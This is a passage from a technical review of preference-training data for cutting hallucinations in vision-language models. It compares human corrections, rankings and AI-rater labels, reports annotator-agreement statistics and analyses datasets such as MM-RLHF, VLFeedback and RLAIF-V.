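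Coverage rose with fine-tuning and fell with preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their final models avoid uncertain statements and leave out some details. They also list a 13B version of RLHF-V with a coverage of 46.1%, the lowest of the models of that size. They give no figure for Muffin, so it is impossible to tell how much of the low coverage is due to the corrections.

Fine-tuning on better text can increase hallucination if the text describes more than the model can see. In an experiment reported in an appendix, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned RLHF-V on 1,200 detailed descriptions written by GPT-4V. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its responses with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. They suggest that training a model on descriptions beyond its abilities teaches it to hallucinate. The corrections in OPA-DPO stay close to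 the model's own level of detail, which may be why fine-tuning on them had the opposite effect. A correction such as "15:26" could still encourage hallucination, because a model that cannot read the clock may learn only to state a time with confidence.

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that unfamiliar wording alone does little harm. Its method, SENTINEL, has the model write several candidates for the next sentence of a description, uses two object detectors to find those with invented objects, and pairs an accurate candidate with a false one. Training on 8,600 such pairs cut LLaVA-1.5's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 4.3%. When GPT-4 rewrote both sentences in each pair, the rate was 4.8%. However, the facts in the accurate sentences originally came from the model, so the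 rewriting changed the wording without adding anything the model could not see.

Together, these results suggest that when a model sometimes gets a claim right, its own accurate samples can serve as the preferred text. If it never does, someone has to write the correction, and fine-tuning the model beforehand makes that correction easier to learn.

OPA-DPO's results also depend on its other components. One trains the model to give a correct response a higher probability with the original image than with a copy that has 30% of its pixels masked. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* that such comparisons do not follow exactly from the DPO derivation, because the rescaling factor *Z* depends on the image and cancels only when both responses belong to the same image, as they do in RLHF-V's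 pairs.

### Highlighted spans against rankings in text

Yu and colleagues argue against rankings on the assumption that annotators disagree about them, and they write that corrections greatly improve annotation quality. Their paper and its appendix report no agreement rate for either rankings or corrections. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, measured agreement on both rankings and detailed feedback, but only for text.

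Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, wrote two long answers to each of a set of demanding questions about a document. Four annotators highlighted the spans they liked or disliked in both answers, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer. The same people gave both kinds of feedback on the same responses, which removes several of the differences in the RLHF-V comparison.

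All four annotators judged the same 100 items, and their rankings agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the choices were evenly split, 0.47 would mean that two annotators gave the same ranking about 74% of the time. Agreement on the exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues do not regard this as a conflict, because annotators did not have to mark every flaw and might well endorse each other's marks. Detailed feedback therefore does not guarantee matching labels. The small agreement test for M-HalDetect suggests that labels for image descriptions may be more consistent.

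The annotators disliked an average of 4.7 spans per answer. Llama then rewrote its own answer one disliked span at a time, which produced a chain of versions, each with one more edit. The researchers trained copies of Llama on different kinds of pairs and had people and an AI judge compare the results. They summarize the outcomes as Elo ratings:

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, AI judge |
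|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Two answers, ranked by a person | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and fully edited answer | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Neighboring versions, sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Neighboring versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The gap of 169 points between the last row and the ranked pairs means that human judges would prefer the model trained on edits about 73% of the time. The human evaluation covered only 263 comparisons, and its 95% interval for this gap runs from 4 to 247 points. The AI judge made 2,898 comparisons and found a larger gap. Collecting the spans, reasons and ranking together took 455 seconds per pair of answers, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a ranking alone, because annotators spent most of the time reading.

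Pairs with the fully edited answer did about as well as an equal number of pairs with a single edit, even though their two versions differ in several places and the label does not show which edit mattered. More precise credit assignment therefore seems to have added little here. Edits may help because someone has deliberately improved the preferred answer in both kinds of pair, which makes the winner clearer than in most ranked pairs. The improved text was not enough by itself, since ordinary fine-tuning on the fully edited answers left the rating at 1377.

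This is better evidence against rankings than RLHF-V's comparison, but it does not isolate ambiguity. The edited answers contain improvements that neither original had. The researchers also chose the best loss for each kind of pair, using DPO for the rankings and a variant designed for similar responses on the edits. The annotators judged relevance, depth and style as well as accuracy, so the result may not apply to errors about images.

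AI models can also change much more of a response than RLHF-V's annotators do when they edit it. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) reports an overlap score of 43 out of 100 between text responses and their AI revisions, compared with 39 between two separate responses from the same model.

CH-Wang and colleagues found that ordinary DPO could make the model's output collapse when the two responses in a pair differed by only one edit. DPO rewards only raising the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, so its loss can fall while both become less likely. If the probability of the correct answer, "ten past ten", drops from 5% to 2% and that of "half past three" drops from 40% to 4%, the loss falls even though the model now gives the correct time less often. Yang and colleagues guard against this by adding a term that penalizes any fall in the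 preferred response's probability. Yu and colleagues reported no such collapse in RLHF-V, even after seven passes through the corrections.

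## MM-RLHF and Multimodal RewardBench: careful rankings and how far annotators agree

The crowdworkers who ranked answers for LLaVA-RLHF cost about 30 cents per comparison. Annotators with more time, separate criteria and expert supervision might produce less ambiguous rankings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried this on a much larger scale in *MM-RLHF*. More than 50 annotators worked for two months, while eight experts in multimodal AI checked their work and had poor annotations redone. The resulting dataset has more than 120,000 preference pairs.

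MM-RLHF uses about 30,000 prompts selected from a pool of 10 million. Roughly 24,000 concern images, 4,200 concern videos and 2,000 test safety. Four large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered each image or safety prompt, and three answered each video prompt. Annotators spent more than eight minutes on average on each image question with long answers. At that rate, the 9,575 such questions alone needed almost 1,300 hours.

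### Separate scores, then one ranking

Annotators first scored each response on five-level scales for helpfulness, ethics and faithfulness to the image, and noted their reasons. They then ranked all the responses to the prompt and explained the ranking.

For the café photograph, the scores would show faithfulness and helpfulness separately, whereas a ranking alone combines them. Description A mentions a waiter who isn't there, and the lowest level of the faithfulness scale covers "references to non-existent objects". Description B only gets the clock wrong, so it would score higher for faithfulness, but A would probably score higher for helpfulness because it covers more of the scene. If an annotator then ranks A first, the scores suggest that the annotator noticed the waiter error but gave more weight to helpfulness.

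The scales can also cause disagreement. A "mostly correct" description with some inaccurate details belongs on the second level, and a "generally accurate" one with minor errors belongs on the third, so annotators could place B on either.

MM-RLHF sets no fixed rule for combining the scores into an overall ranking. Annotators had to "comprehensively consider all criteria", so they still decided for themselves how many true claims make up for a false one. LLaVA-RLHF at least told its crowdworkers to put honesty first. Developers could use MM-RLHF's scores to estimate how much weight each annotator gave each criterion, or to apply their own weights, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods make little use of the scores and written reasons.

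### Ties and answers written by hand

When several responses were equally poor, annotators wrote a correct answer, which became the preferred response. When several were equally good, they made a worse version by inserting errors. Both steps produce pairs with a clear winner, much like RLHF-V's corrections, and an annotator's answer can supply a fact that no model got right. One geometry problem in the data doesn't include enough information to find the requested side length. Two of the models tried to solve it anyway, while the human annotators pointed out that the question was incomplete.

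These steps apply only when an annotator sees a tie. An annotator who counts one false claim as heavily as four true ones would score both café descriptions at zero, and might write a better one. Annotators who use any other weight would prefer one of the two flawed descriptions and rank them.

Ties may have been common. If every model had answered every prompt and annotators had never marked a tie, the original responses would have yielded about 167,000 pairs, but the dataset has about 120,000. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference, and some of it may come from responses they discarded.

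They also report a difficulty that more careful work did not remove. Long responses with only minor errors can be hard to tell apart "even for skilled multimodal annotators". They use this to argue for human annotation, because AI raters did worse, but it also means that their rankings are least certain for the mixed responses that detailed prompts produce.

### A reward model that writes its reasons first

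Zhang and colleagues trained a critique-based reward model on the annotators' reasons as well as their rankings. It first writes a critique of a response, then scores the response with the critique as an additional input. If an annotator noted that a description "invents a waiter", the model learns to include this in its critique, and the score can depend on it.

With *c* for the critique and *c<sub>t</sub>* for its token at position *t*, the training loss has two parts:

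$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t \log \pi(c_t \mid I,x,y,c_{<t}) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w,c_w) - r(I,x,y_l,c_l)\big)$$

The first part trains the model to reproduce the critique, and the second is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. During training, the scoring part receives critiques based on the annotators' notes, so that the model's early mistakes in writing critiques do not affect it. In use, it receives the model's own critiques. If the model wrongly writes that the time on the clock is correct, the error can carry over into the score.

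The annotators' notes were accurate but short, so GPT-4o expanded them into fuller critiques, under instructions not to add anything speculative. The researchers compared several versions of the model on 170 held-out pairs:

| Version | Pairs ranked correctly | Questions with every pair correct | Pairs correct, long answers | Pairs correct, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, no critique | 75% | 50% | 70% | 79% |
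| Critiques learned from the original notes | 79% | 57% | 92% | 68% |
| Critiques learned from the expanded notes | 85% | 67% | 100% | 71% |
| Annotators' notes supplied during the test | 93% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

Learning from the original notes helped the model rank about seven more of the 170 pairs correctly, which could be chance. Learning from the expanded notes added about ten more. Since GPT-4o was supposed to expand the notes without adding new observations, this second gain probably came from fuller wording that was easier to learn from.

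The benefit was largest for long answers, where a ranking alone reveals least about which claims mattered. On short answers, models that wrote critiques did slightly worse than the model that only scored. Each category had only about ten questions, so these differences are tentative. Averaging the scores from several critiques did not help, because an occasional inaccurate critique skewed the average.

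In the last row, the notes supplied during the test came from the same annotation process as the rankings, and a note may more or less state the verdict. The 93% therefore shows that the model can turn a human assessment into a score and that most of its remaining errors come from writing poor critiques, but not that the rankings were right. Notes by a second annotator who had not seen the first one's ranking would have tested that better.

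### Better answers, about as many hallucinations

Zhang and colleagues then trained several models on the rankings with a variant of DPO. It uses every pair whose responses have different ranks, and sets β separately for each pair from the reward model's score gap δ:

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\big(1 + w(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

Here *w* is a constant that limits the adjustment, unrelated to the weight on errors, and *k* controls how quickly β rises. With both at the default of 0.5 and β<sub>0</sub> at 0.1, a pair with no gap gets a β of 0.10, a pair with a gap of two points gets 0.13, and no pair can exceed 0.15. Clear pairs therefore have at most 50% more influence at the start of training. *DA-DPO* gave clear pairs less influence, but the correct order of its pairs was largely known in advance.

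The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision, a later model in the LLaVA family:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation: win rate on WildVision | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| MMHal-Bench: average rating (0 to 6) | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| MMHal-Bench: answers with a hallucination | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Object test: responses with a hallucinated object | 44.0% | 41.7% |
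| Object test: object mentions that were hallucinated | 8.5% | 7.7% |

The answers became much more appealing and informative, but the model hallucinated almost as often as before. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rates of two smaller models also changed little, from 55.2% to 55.4% and from 49.0% to 46.3%. LLaVA-RLHF had shown a similar pattern after training on much cheaper rankings.

This is evidence that careful rankings are not enough to fix hallucination, though it doesn't establish that ambiguity was the cause. The dataset covers many goals besides accuracy, including safety, where the gains were large. The preferred responses also came mostly from much bigger models, and training a small model to describe things it cannot see may teach it to guess.

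Nor did Zhang and colleagues publish an agreement rate, so it is unclear how often a second annotator would have produced the same ranking.

### Multimodal RewardBench: correctness before preference

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, did measure agreement. Their benchmark tests reward models on 5,211 pairs of responses. Existing answer keys or similar data supplied many of the labels, but long descriptions and open-ended answers needed human judgment. Three annotators, recruited through the data-labeling company Surge AI at $250 an hour, answered three questions about each of these pairs:

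1. Does the first response contain a major error or omission?
2. Does the second?
3. Which response is better, or are they about equal?

A majority vote settles each question. If only one response is correct, it is preferred. Otherwise, the third question decides the label. Yasunaga and colleagues dropped pairs when the three annotators gave three different answers to the third question or when most of them called the responses equal. They did not report how many pairs they dropped for these reasons.

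Annotators decided 623 of the published pairs in these general categories on correctness and 654 on preference. For pairs of long captions, the counts were 402 and 389. Although annotators were asked about correctness first, about half of the published comparisons still depended on a general preference, for which they weighed helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail as they saw fit.

The café pair could fall into either group. If a misread clock is a major error, both descriptions are incorrect and annotators choose by preference, which is ambiguous. If it is a minor error, B counts as correct and A's invented waiter probably makes A incorrect, so B wins. The procedure therefore shifts part of the disagreement from which description is better to whether an error is major.

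For exam and mathematics questions, the researchers paired an answer that reached the right result with one that did not. They discarded 20% of the prompts because all ten sampled answers were right or all ten were wrong. Experts then checked the reasoning behind the right answers and rejected 40% of the remaining samples as flawed, which left about 48% of the original set. The benchmark therefore leaves out answers that mix a correct result with false steps, which were evidently common.

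### How clearer instructions raised agreement

In pilot rounds, all three annotators gave the same verdict on a response's correctness 61% of the time. Some had flagged doubtful points, such as whether the liquid in a photograph of a garage floor was water or oil. Yasunaga and colleagues then told annotators to focus on major errors and omissions, and unanimous verdicts rose to 75%. When annotators compared the two responses, what the paper calls "non-disagreement" rose from 63% to 75%.

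The two 75% figures measure different kinds of agreement. Three people answering yes or no by coin flip would all agree 25% of the time. The researchers do not define non-disagreement, but if it means that no two annotators picked opposite winners, three people choosing at random among "first", "second" and "equal" would achieve it 56% of the time. On that reading, the annotators agreed more reliably about correctness than about which response was better.

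In the pilot, a few lines of instruction removed more than a third of the split verdicts on correctness, which is good evidence that some of the disagreement came from the task. But part of the improvement came from asking annotators to overlook small and debatable errors. People would agree on such labels more often, but a reward model trained on them would learn little about a wrong color or a slightly wrong count.

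Even the revised instructions contain a mistake. The list of major errors describes a "reasoning error" as answering the question fully "with accurate reasoning and a consistent final answer", which is the opposite of an error. Most annotators probably understood what was meant.

### Agreement on marked errors

Asking annotators to mark errors would be an obvious replacement for ranking if they agreed more about the marks. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* has the most detailed figures on this agreement for answers about images. Three annotators marked the hallucinated spans in each of 20,000 answers, in four languages, and labeled each span as an invention, a wrong description, misread text, a miscount or something else.

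The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha values, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The right-hand column covers only answers in which all the annotators found a hallucination.

| Answers | Is there a hallucination? | What type is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random model outputs | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Model outputs chosen with the help of an AI judge | 0.46 | 0.50 |
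| Answers written by people, each with one intended type of error | 0.57 | 0.63 |

In the version of alpha used for the middle column, 0.41 means that two annotators gave the same verdict on about 70% of answers, and 0.57 means about 78%. Annotators in Multimodal RewardBench were unanimous on 75% of correctness verdicts, which would be about 0.67 on the same scale. People seem to agree more about whether an answer has a major error than about whether it has any error, though the two groups of annotators and their material also differed.

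Annotators agreed most when a writer had planted a single type of error for them to find, but this does not prove that additional errors reduce agreement. Outputs chosen with the AI judge had three or more marked spans more often than random outputs did, yet annotators agreed slightly more about the judge-chosen ones. Several obvious errors may be easier to agree on than one doubtful detail. Agreement also varied by model, with alpha for the presence of a hallucination ranging from 0.30 for answers by Qwen3-VL to 0.50 for those by Gemma 3 across the two sets of model outputs.

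Annotators agreed less about where an error begins and ends. For the outputs chosen with the AI judge, the average overlap between two annotators' marks was 0.42, or 0.31 if the error type also had to match. Overlap is the number of characters both annotators marked divided by the number at least one marked.

Annotators can agree that an answer contains an error but mark different amounts of text. In one published example, a model wrote that a black sheep was grazing, and all three annotators labeled this as invention. One marked the entire 168-character answer, another marked two stretches totaling 111 characters, and the third marked four stretches totaling 90. Their average overlap was only 0.59. A developer who needs to know which answers are false can tolerate this, but a method that rewards or penalizes particular words will receive a different training signal from each annotator.

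### Flags and rankings by the same people

A direct comparison of the two kinds of feedback requires the same people to give both on the same material. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for generated images. Its dataset covers posters, logos and other graphic designs, so a "hallucination" is a departure from the written request rather than a false statement about a picture, and the results may not carry over to image descriptions.

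Two groups of five professional designers ranked the work of four image generators. For 160 of the requests, they also labeled each design as having no hallucination, a minor one or a major one. They agreed slightly less on these labels than on the rankings. Krippendorff's alpha for the labels was 0.141 in one group and 0.165 in the other, compared with about 0.19 for the rankings.

Most of the disagreement concerned small errors. The designers split only between "none" and "minor" on more than half of the designs, and only between "minor" and "major" on 5%. They also used different thresholds, with the strictest designer calling 26% of designs major failures and the most lenient calling 3%. Clearer definitions might help, as they did for Multimodal RewardBench.

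The rankings were not reliable either. Across the dataset's nine criteria, the designers split three to two on 46.6% of pairs and were unanimous on 17.3%. At these rates, two randomly chosen designers would agree on about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement, measured by rank correlation, was roughly twice as high on whether the requested text appeared correctly as on color harmony. Rankings too can therefore be more consistent when the question is easier to check.

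Zhu and colleagues argue that the designers shared a weak common order rather than forming rival camps. They found fewer cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, than random rankings would produce. But this test would not detect the disagreement in the café example. If people differ only in the weight they put on errors, the majority always agrees with the person whose weight is in the middle. That person's preferences contain no cycles, so the majority's don't either.

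### High agreement on whole answers

People can agree well when they compare whole answers about an image. In *LPOI*, Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim (2025) asked three crowdworkers to choose the more accurate of two such answers. The study used 80 image-question pairs to compare the researchers' new training method with two older ones. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.627 to 0.823, compared with 0.41 to 0.57 for judging whether an answer contains a hallucination.

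Several things made the task easier. The workers were those who had done best in earlier tests. They judged accuracy alone and had to choose "tie" if both answers were factually incorrect, so they didn't have to rank two incorrect answers. Some of the answers were also very short. In one example, each answer is a single sentence, the first about a name written in stones and a backpack, and the second about a man sitting on a ledge.

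The instructions were not fully consistent, since they also told workers that the chosen answer "does not have to be perfect". A worker could read this as permission to choose the less flawed of two incorrect answers. Agreement was high anyway, perhaps because workers rarely had to choose between two incorrect answers.

The tie rule would leave many pairs of detailed captions unranked. Wang and colleagues found errors in 63% of Gemini 3 Pro's captions of difficult images. At that rate, if the errors in two captions are independent, both captions would contain an error in about 40% of pairs, and those pairs would be ties. Annotators would agree on them, but a reward model could not learn from the labels which flawed caption was better.

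### Ratings against rankings

An annotator's preference can also depend on whether they are asked to rate responses or rank them. In an early study of text, *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single responses and, separately, rankings of pairs of the same responses. They checked whether the higher-rated response had also won the comparison. The two methods gave different results for 58% of 500 human comparisons and 59.4% of 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5.

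The figure includes equal ratings as well as reversals, so it overstates the disagreement. If two responses both received a 6 and one of them won the comparison, the pair counted as inconsistent. Equal ratings were probably common, since about 80% of ratings were above 4 and people often gave a perfect 7. The inconsistent pairs were also closer in perceived quality than the others.

Some conflicts did reflect a change in what annotators valued. Bansal and colleagues describe cases in which people rated the denser response higher but preferred the more accurate one in a direct comparison. Café description A could likewise get the higher rating for its detail but lose to B side by side, where the invented waiter stands out. The weight *w* would then depend on whether people are asked to rate or compare, as well as on the person.

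Whether people rated or ranked responses also affected which training method appeared to work better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of several responses. When people judged by ranking, the responses picked by the ranking-trained model beat the original model's by 11.2 percentage points, and those picked by the rating-trained model beat them by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the leads were 4 and 5 points, respectively. A test that uses rankings may therefore favor a model trained on rankings.

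Zhang and colleagues collected both scores and rankings from the same annotators for MM-RLHF. Comparing the two could show whether such conflicts also occur with images, but they did not report that comparison.

### The missing measurement

The available figures use different measures and materials, so small differences between the rows below mean little:

| Source | Material | Judgment | Chance-corrected agreement |
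|---|---|---|---|
| Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | image answers | which answer is more accurate | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Yasunaga and colleagues | image answers | whether there is a major error | about 0.67 (converted) |
| *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* | image answers | whether there is any hallucination | 0.41 to 0.57 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | text | which answer is better | 0.47 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | text | which spans are good or bad, and why | negligible |
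| Zhu and colleagues | generated designs | how four designs rank | about 0.19 |
| Zhu and colleagues | generated designs | how serious the hallucination is | 0.14 to 0.17 |

In the two studies where the same people ranked responses and marked errors, they agreed on the rankings at least as much as on the marks. These results do not support a general claim that marking errors is more reliable than ranking. The case for marking errors is that it shows which claim is false, even if a second annotator would have marked a longer phrase.

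It is also unknown whether annotators agree less when both responses mix true and false claims. Yu and colleagues asserted in the RLHF-V paper that annotators usually cannot agree on such pairs, and the difficulty that MM-RLHF's annotators had with long answers suggests the same. But none of these studies compared agreement on mixed pairs with agreement on other pairs. Yasunaga and colleagues could make a rough comparison from their existing judgments by reporting agreement separately for pairs with two, one or no correct responses.

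A proper test would start with descriptions whose claims experts had already checked. Several annotators would rank pairs with two accurate descriptions, one accurate and one mixed, or two mixed, and would also mark the errors. Researchers would have to match the three kinds of pair on the gap in overall quality between the two descriptions, because people disagree more when the gap is small, whether or not the descriptions contain errors. If two annotators judged each pair, about 330 pairs of each kind, far fewer than the 120,000 pairs in MM-RLHF, would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 75% to 65%.

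## VLFeedback and RLAIF-V: AI raters in place of people

An AI rater can label far more pairs than people can, and using one model instead of many annotators removes the disagreement between them. But if the task doesn't define which of two flawed descriptions is better, the choice is as ambiguous for a model as it is for a person, and the model's biases will determine the label.

*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) was the first large dataset of this kind for multimodal models. It contains 82,400 instructions about 67,000 images. For each instruction, at least four models from a pool of 12 wrote a response. GPT-4V rated every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and gave a short reason for each rating. In each pair of responses to the same instruction, the one with the higher average rating became the preferred response, and the researchers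 dropped pairs with equal averages. Four responses per instruction would make about 494,000 pairs, but the dataset has 399,400, so ties were probably common. Rating all the responses to one instruction cost about $0.004, or roughly $330 for the whole dataset.

### How an average settles the café pair

Most of the models had average ethics ratings between 4.6 and 5, so for ordinary images the ranking depends mainly on helpfulness and faithfulness. One point of helpfulness offsets one point of faithfulness. If GPT-4V gave café description A a 5 for helpfulness and a 2 for faithfulness, and gave B a 3 for each, A would win. If A got a 4 for helpfulness, the two would tie and the pair would be dropped from the data. How much an error counts therefore depends on how many points GPT-4V takes off for it, which the instructions do not specify.

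GPT-4V deducted points unevenly. Li and colleagues describe two pairs of answers on which every human annotator disagreed with it. One pair answered a question about whether a white-framed clock hung on the wall. There was such a clock, but GPT-4V missed it and preferred the answer that said there wasn't. It still gave the other answer, which it thought was false, a 5 for helpfulness.

The other pair answered a question about the main objects in a picture of cattle. The first answer was a single sentence naming a cow and a calf in a barn. The second was a long paragraph full of phrases such as "could possibly be", which wrongly called the picture black and white and mentioned ear tags that the annotators considered invented. GPT-4V marked the calf as nonexistent and gave the short answer a 1 for both faithfulness and helpfulness. It flagged the black-and-white error in the long answer but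 gave that answer a 3 for faithfulness and a 4 for helpfulness. GPT-4V deducted four helpfulness points from the short cattle answer for a supposed error, although it had deducted none from the clock answer for one.

### What 76% agreement can hide

To check the ratings, Li and colleagues had people compare 200 pairs from the dataset. GPT-4V's ratings matched people's choices 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with one another. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V can reliably stand in for human annotators.

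GPT-4V and people may handle difficult pairs differently despite the equal figures. If people all agree on 52% of pairs and choose at random on the other 48%, two people will agree on 52% + 24% = 76% of pairs. A model that matches them on the clear pairs and always picks the more hedged answer on the rest will also agree with any one person 76% of the time.

The two sets of labels would train very different reward models. People's random choices favor neither style, so they add no bonus for hedging. If hedging is unrelated to the outcome on clear pairs, the more hedged answer wins 74% of the time in the AI rater's labels, which gives a fitted bonus of about 1.05 points. Checking the AI rater for consistency would not reveal the problem, because it would produce the same labels again.

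Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model, on VLFeedback with DPO. Its score rose from 2.89 to 3.02 on MMHal-Bench and from 1,439 to 1,540 on the perception part of MME, a general test of visual abilities. When they instead labeled the longest response as the best, the MME score fell to 1,334, so GPT-4V's ratings reflect more than a preference for length.

VLFeedback's AI ratings are less useful against hallucination. In a comparison using 1,400 prompts from each dataset, training on RLHF-V's human corrections improved the MMHal-Bench result, while training on VLFeedback left it about the same. VLFeedback did better on general ability, as expected from its wider range of tasks.

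### Hedges and stock phrases

In November 2026, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, tested directly whether AI raters reward style. They took LLaVA-1.5's answers to the 96 questions in MMHal-Bench and changed the wording by fixed rules. "There is" became "there appears to be", a stock opening referred to the visual information in the image, and a filler sentence at the end praised the picture's clarity. None of the edits added an object or detail. Three recent models then scored both versions from 0 to 6 under the benchmark's usual instructions:

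| AI rater | Original score | Score after edits | Answers flagged as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 54, then 51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 60, then 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 61, then 58 |

The score increases of 0.17 to 0.20 points before rounding were statistically significant for all three raters. The number of flagged answers also fell each time, but only by one to three out of 96, which is weak evidence on its own.

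The edits that added hedges also made the answers longer, in one published example from 10 words to 34, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of hedging. A hedge also weakens a claim, and a rater could reasonably be more lenient toward "there appears to be a waiter" than toward "there is a waiter". But the rules hedged true and false statements alike, so the hedges did not indicate which statements to doubt. The benchmark's instructions leave out the image, and a rater that can see it may behave differently.

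GPT-4V had access to the images when it rated VLFeedback. Liang and colleagues compared preferred and rejected responses whose lengths differed by at most 15%, which largely removes the effect of length. The preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges (2,664 against 1,794). Part of this correlation may come from which model wrote each response. GPT-4V was also one of the 12 models that wrote the responses, and it got by far the highest ratings. If it hedges more than the others, preferred responses would contain more hedges even if hedging had no effect on the ratings.

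After DPO on pairs labeled with these ratings, LLaVA-1.5 used 2.3 times as many hedges across three benchmarks. On MMHal-Bench, the share of its answers with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55%. The same training also reduced its response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 43.7%, so the model learned something about images from the labels as well as learning to hedge.

A bonus of 0.2 points can decide between two close answers, which is also where people disagree, but it can't make a plainly worse answer win. An average increase of 0.2 could mean that one answer in five gains a full point, and in VLFeedback one extra point in any category is enough to turn a tie into a preference. On such pairs, the preferences of human annotators with different tastes would partly cancel out, whereas an AI rater leans in the same direction each time. A majority vote among the three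 raters in the table would not help, because all of them leaned the same way.

### Labels from the model's internal features

Liang and colleagues propose a label that does not depend on a rater's judgment. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a few active "features" out of many thousands. Features often correspond to recognizable concepts, such as zebras or pizza. Liang and colleagues divided them into those that only image tokens can activate, those that only text can activate, and those that either can activate. Phrases such as "seems to" mostly activated text-only features, which the score behind the label leaves out.

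If *S<sub>T</sub>* is the set of shared features that a response activates and *S<sub>V</sub>* is the set that the image activates, the grounding score is

$$\text{Ground} = \frac{|S_V \cap S_T|}{|S_T|}$$

A response that activates 50 shared features, 40 of which the image also activates, scores 0.8. The higher-scoring response becomes the preferred one. With labels chosen this way, preferred responses had almost the same number of hedges as rejected ones (1.02 times as many).

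However, the score does not show how to weigh detail against errors. If every claim in the café descriptions activated its own feature, A would score 8/10 and B 4/5, a tie that the method breaks at random. The method may also miss errors about details. The picture contains a clock, so a clock feature would count as supported whether the description said "ten past ten" or "half past three". Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method and tests mainly concern objects, though they expect the features to reflect some of the surrounding context.

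They trained LLaVA-1.5 on pairs from VLFeedback and, separately, on pairs of its own responses:

| Responses | Labels | Hallucination, AMBER | Coverage, AMBER | Hallucination, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | none | 35.6% | 51.8% | 52.7% |
| VLFeedback | AI rater | 32.7% | 54.3% | 43.7% |
| VLFeedback | grounding score | 17.2% | 48.0% | 18.7% |
| The model's own | AI rater | 28.7% | 50.8% | 42.3% |
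| The model's own | grounding score | 23.8% | 51.0% | 23.0% |

On VLFeedback, the grounding score cut hallucination sharply but also lowered coverage. It ranked the shorter response higher in 76% of pairs, and the typical gap in length was 52%, so its labels had their own style bias, toward brevity. In pairs of the model's own responses, where the typical gap was only 14%, the score still reduced hallucination more than the AI rater did, with slightly higher coverage.

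In another test, Liang and colleagues removed differences in style and length by replacing one object in each of more than 2,000 accurate captions with an object absent from the image. The grounding score was higher for the accurate version in 88% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and on how plausible the false object was. An AI rater chose the accurate version in 79% to 82%. Raters evidently misjudge a fair number of pairs even when style and length don't differ.

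### RLAIF-V: one question per claim

An AI rater can also check each claim in a response separately, rather than judge which response is better. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *RLAIF-V*. Several of them had worked on RLHF-V, and they wanted to get labels without human annotators or a commercial model such as GPT-4V.

RLAIF-V first holds style fixed. The model being trained writes several responses to the same prompt with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The responses share a vocabulary and structure, so differences in style should not correlate with differences in accuracy.

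A language model then splits each response into claims, leaving out opinions. A sentence such as "She seems to be enjoying a quiet break" would therefore not affect a description's score, whereas such sentences were over-rewarded with M-HalDetect's two-class labels. Each claim becomes a yes/no question, and a multimodal model gives a probability for each answer. A claim is rejected if "no" is more probable than "yes", and the response's score is minus the number of rejected claims.

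Here is how the café descriptions might fare, with invented probabilities:

| Question | From | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a dog lie under the table? | A and B | 93% | 5% | accepted |
| Is the woman reading a newspaper? | A | 81% | 16% | accepted |
| Does the clock read half past three? | A | 31% | 66% | rejected |
| Is a waiter standing in the doorway? | A | 8% | 90% | rejected |
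| Does the clock read ten to two? | B | 38% | 59% | rejected |

If the rater accepts all the other claims, A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B becomes the preferred response.

The ranking is unambiguous because the developers chose a rule. Their score does not count true claims, so it effectively gives errors unlimited weight, much like LLaVA-RLHF's instruction to put honesty first. As with M-HalDetect's segment labels, a developer can apply another rule to the same answers. For example, giving errors a weight of 3 would reverse the label.

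### What a count of errors ignores

The errors about the waiter and the clock each lower A's score by one point, however serious they are. The rater's confidence doesn't affect the score either, so a claim it rejects with a probability of 51% lowers the score as much as one it rejects with 99%.

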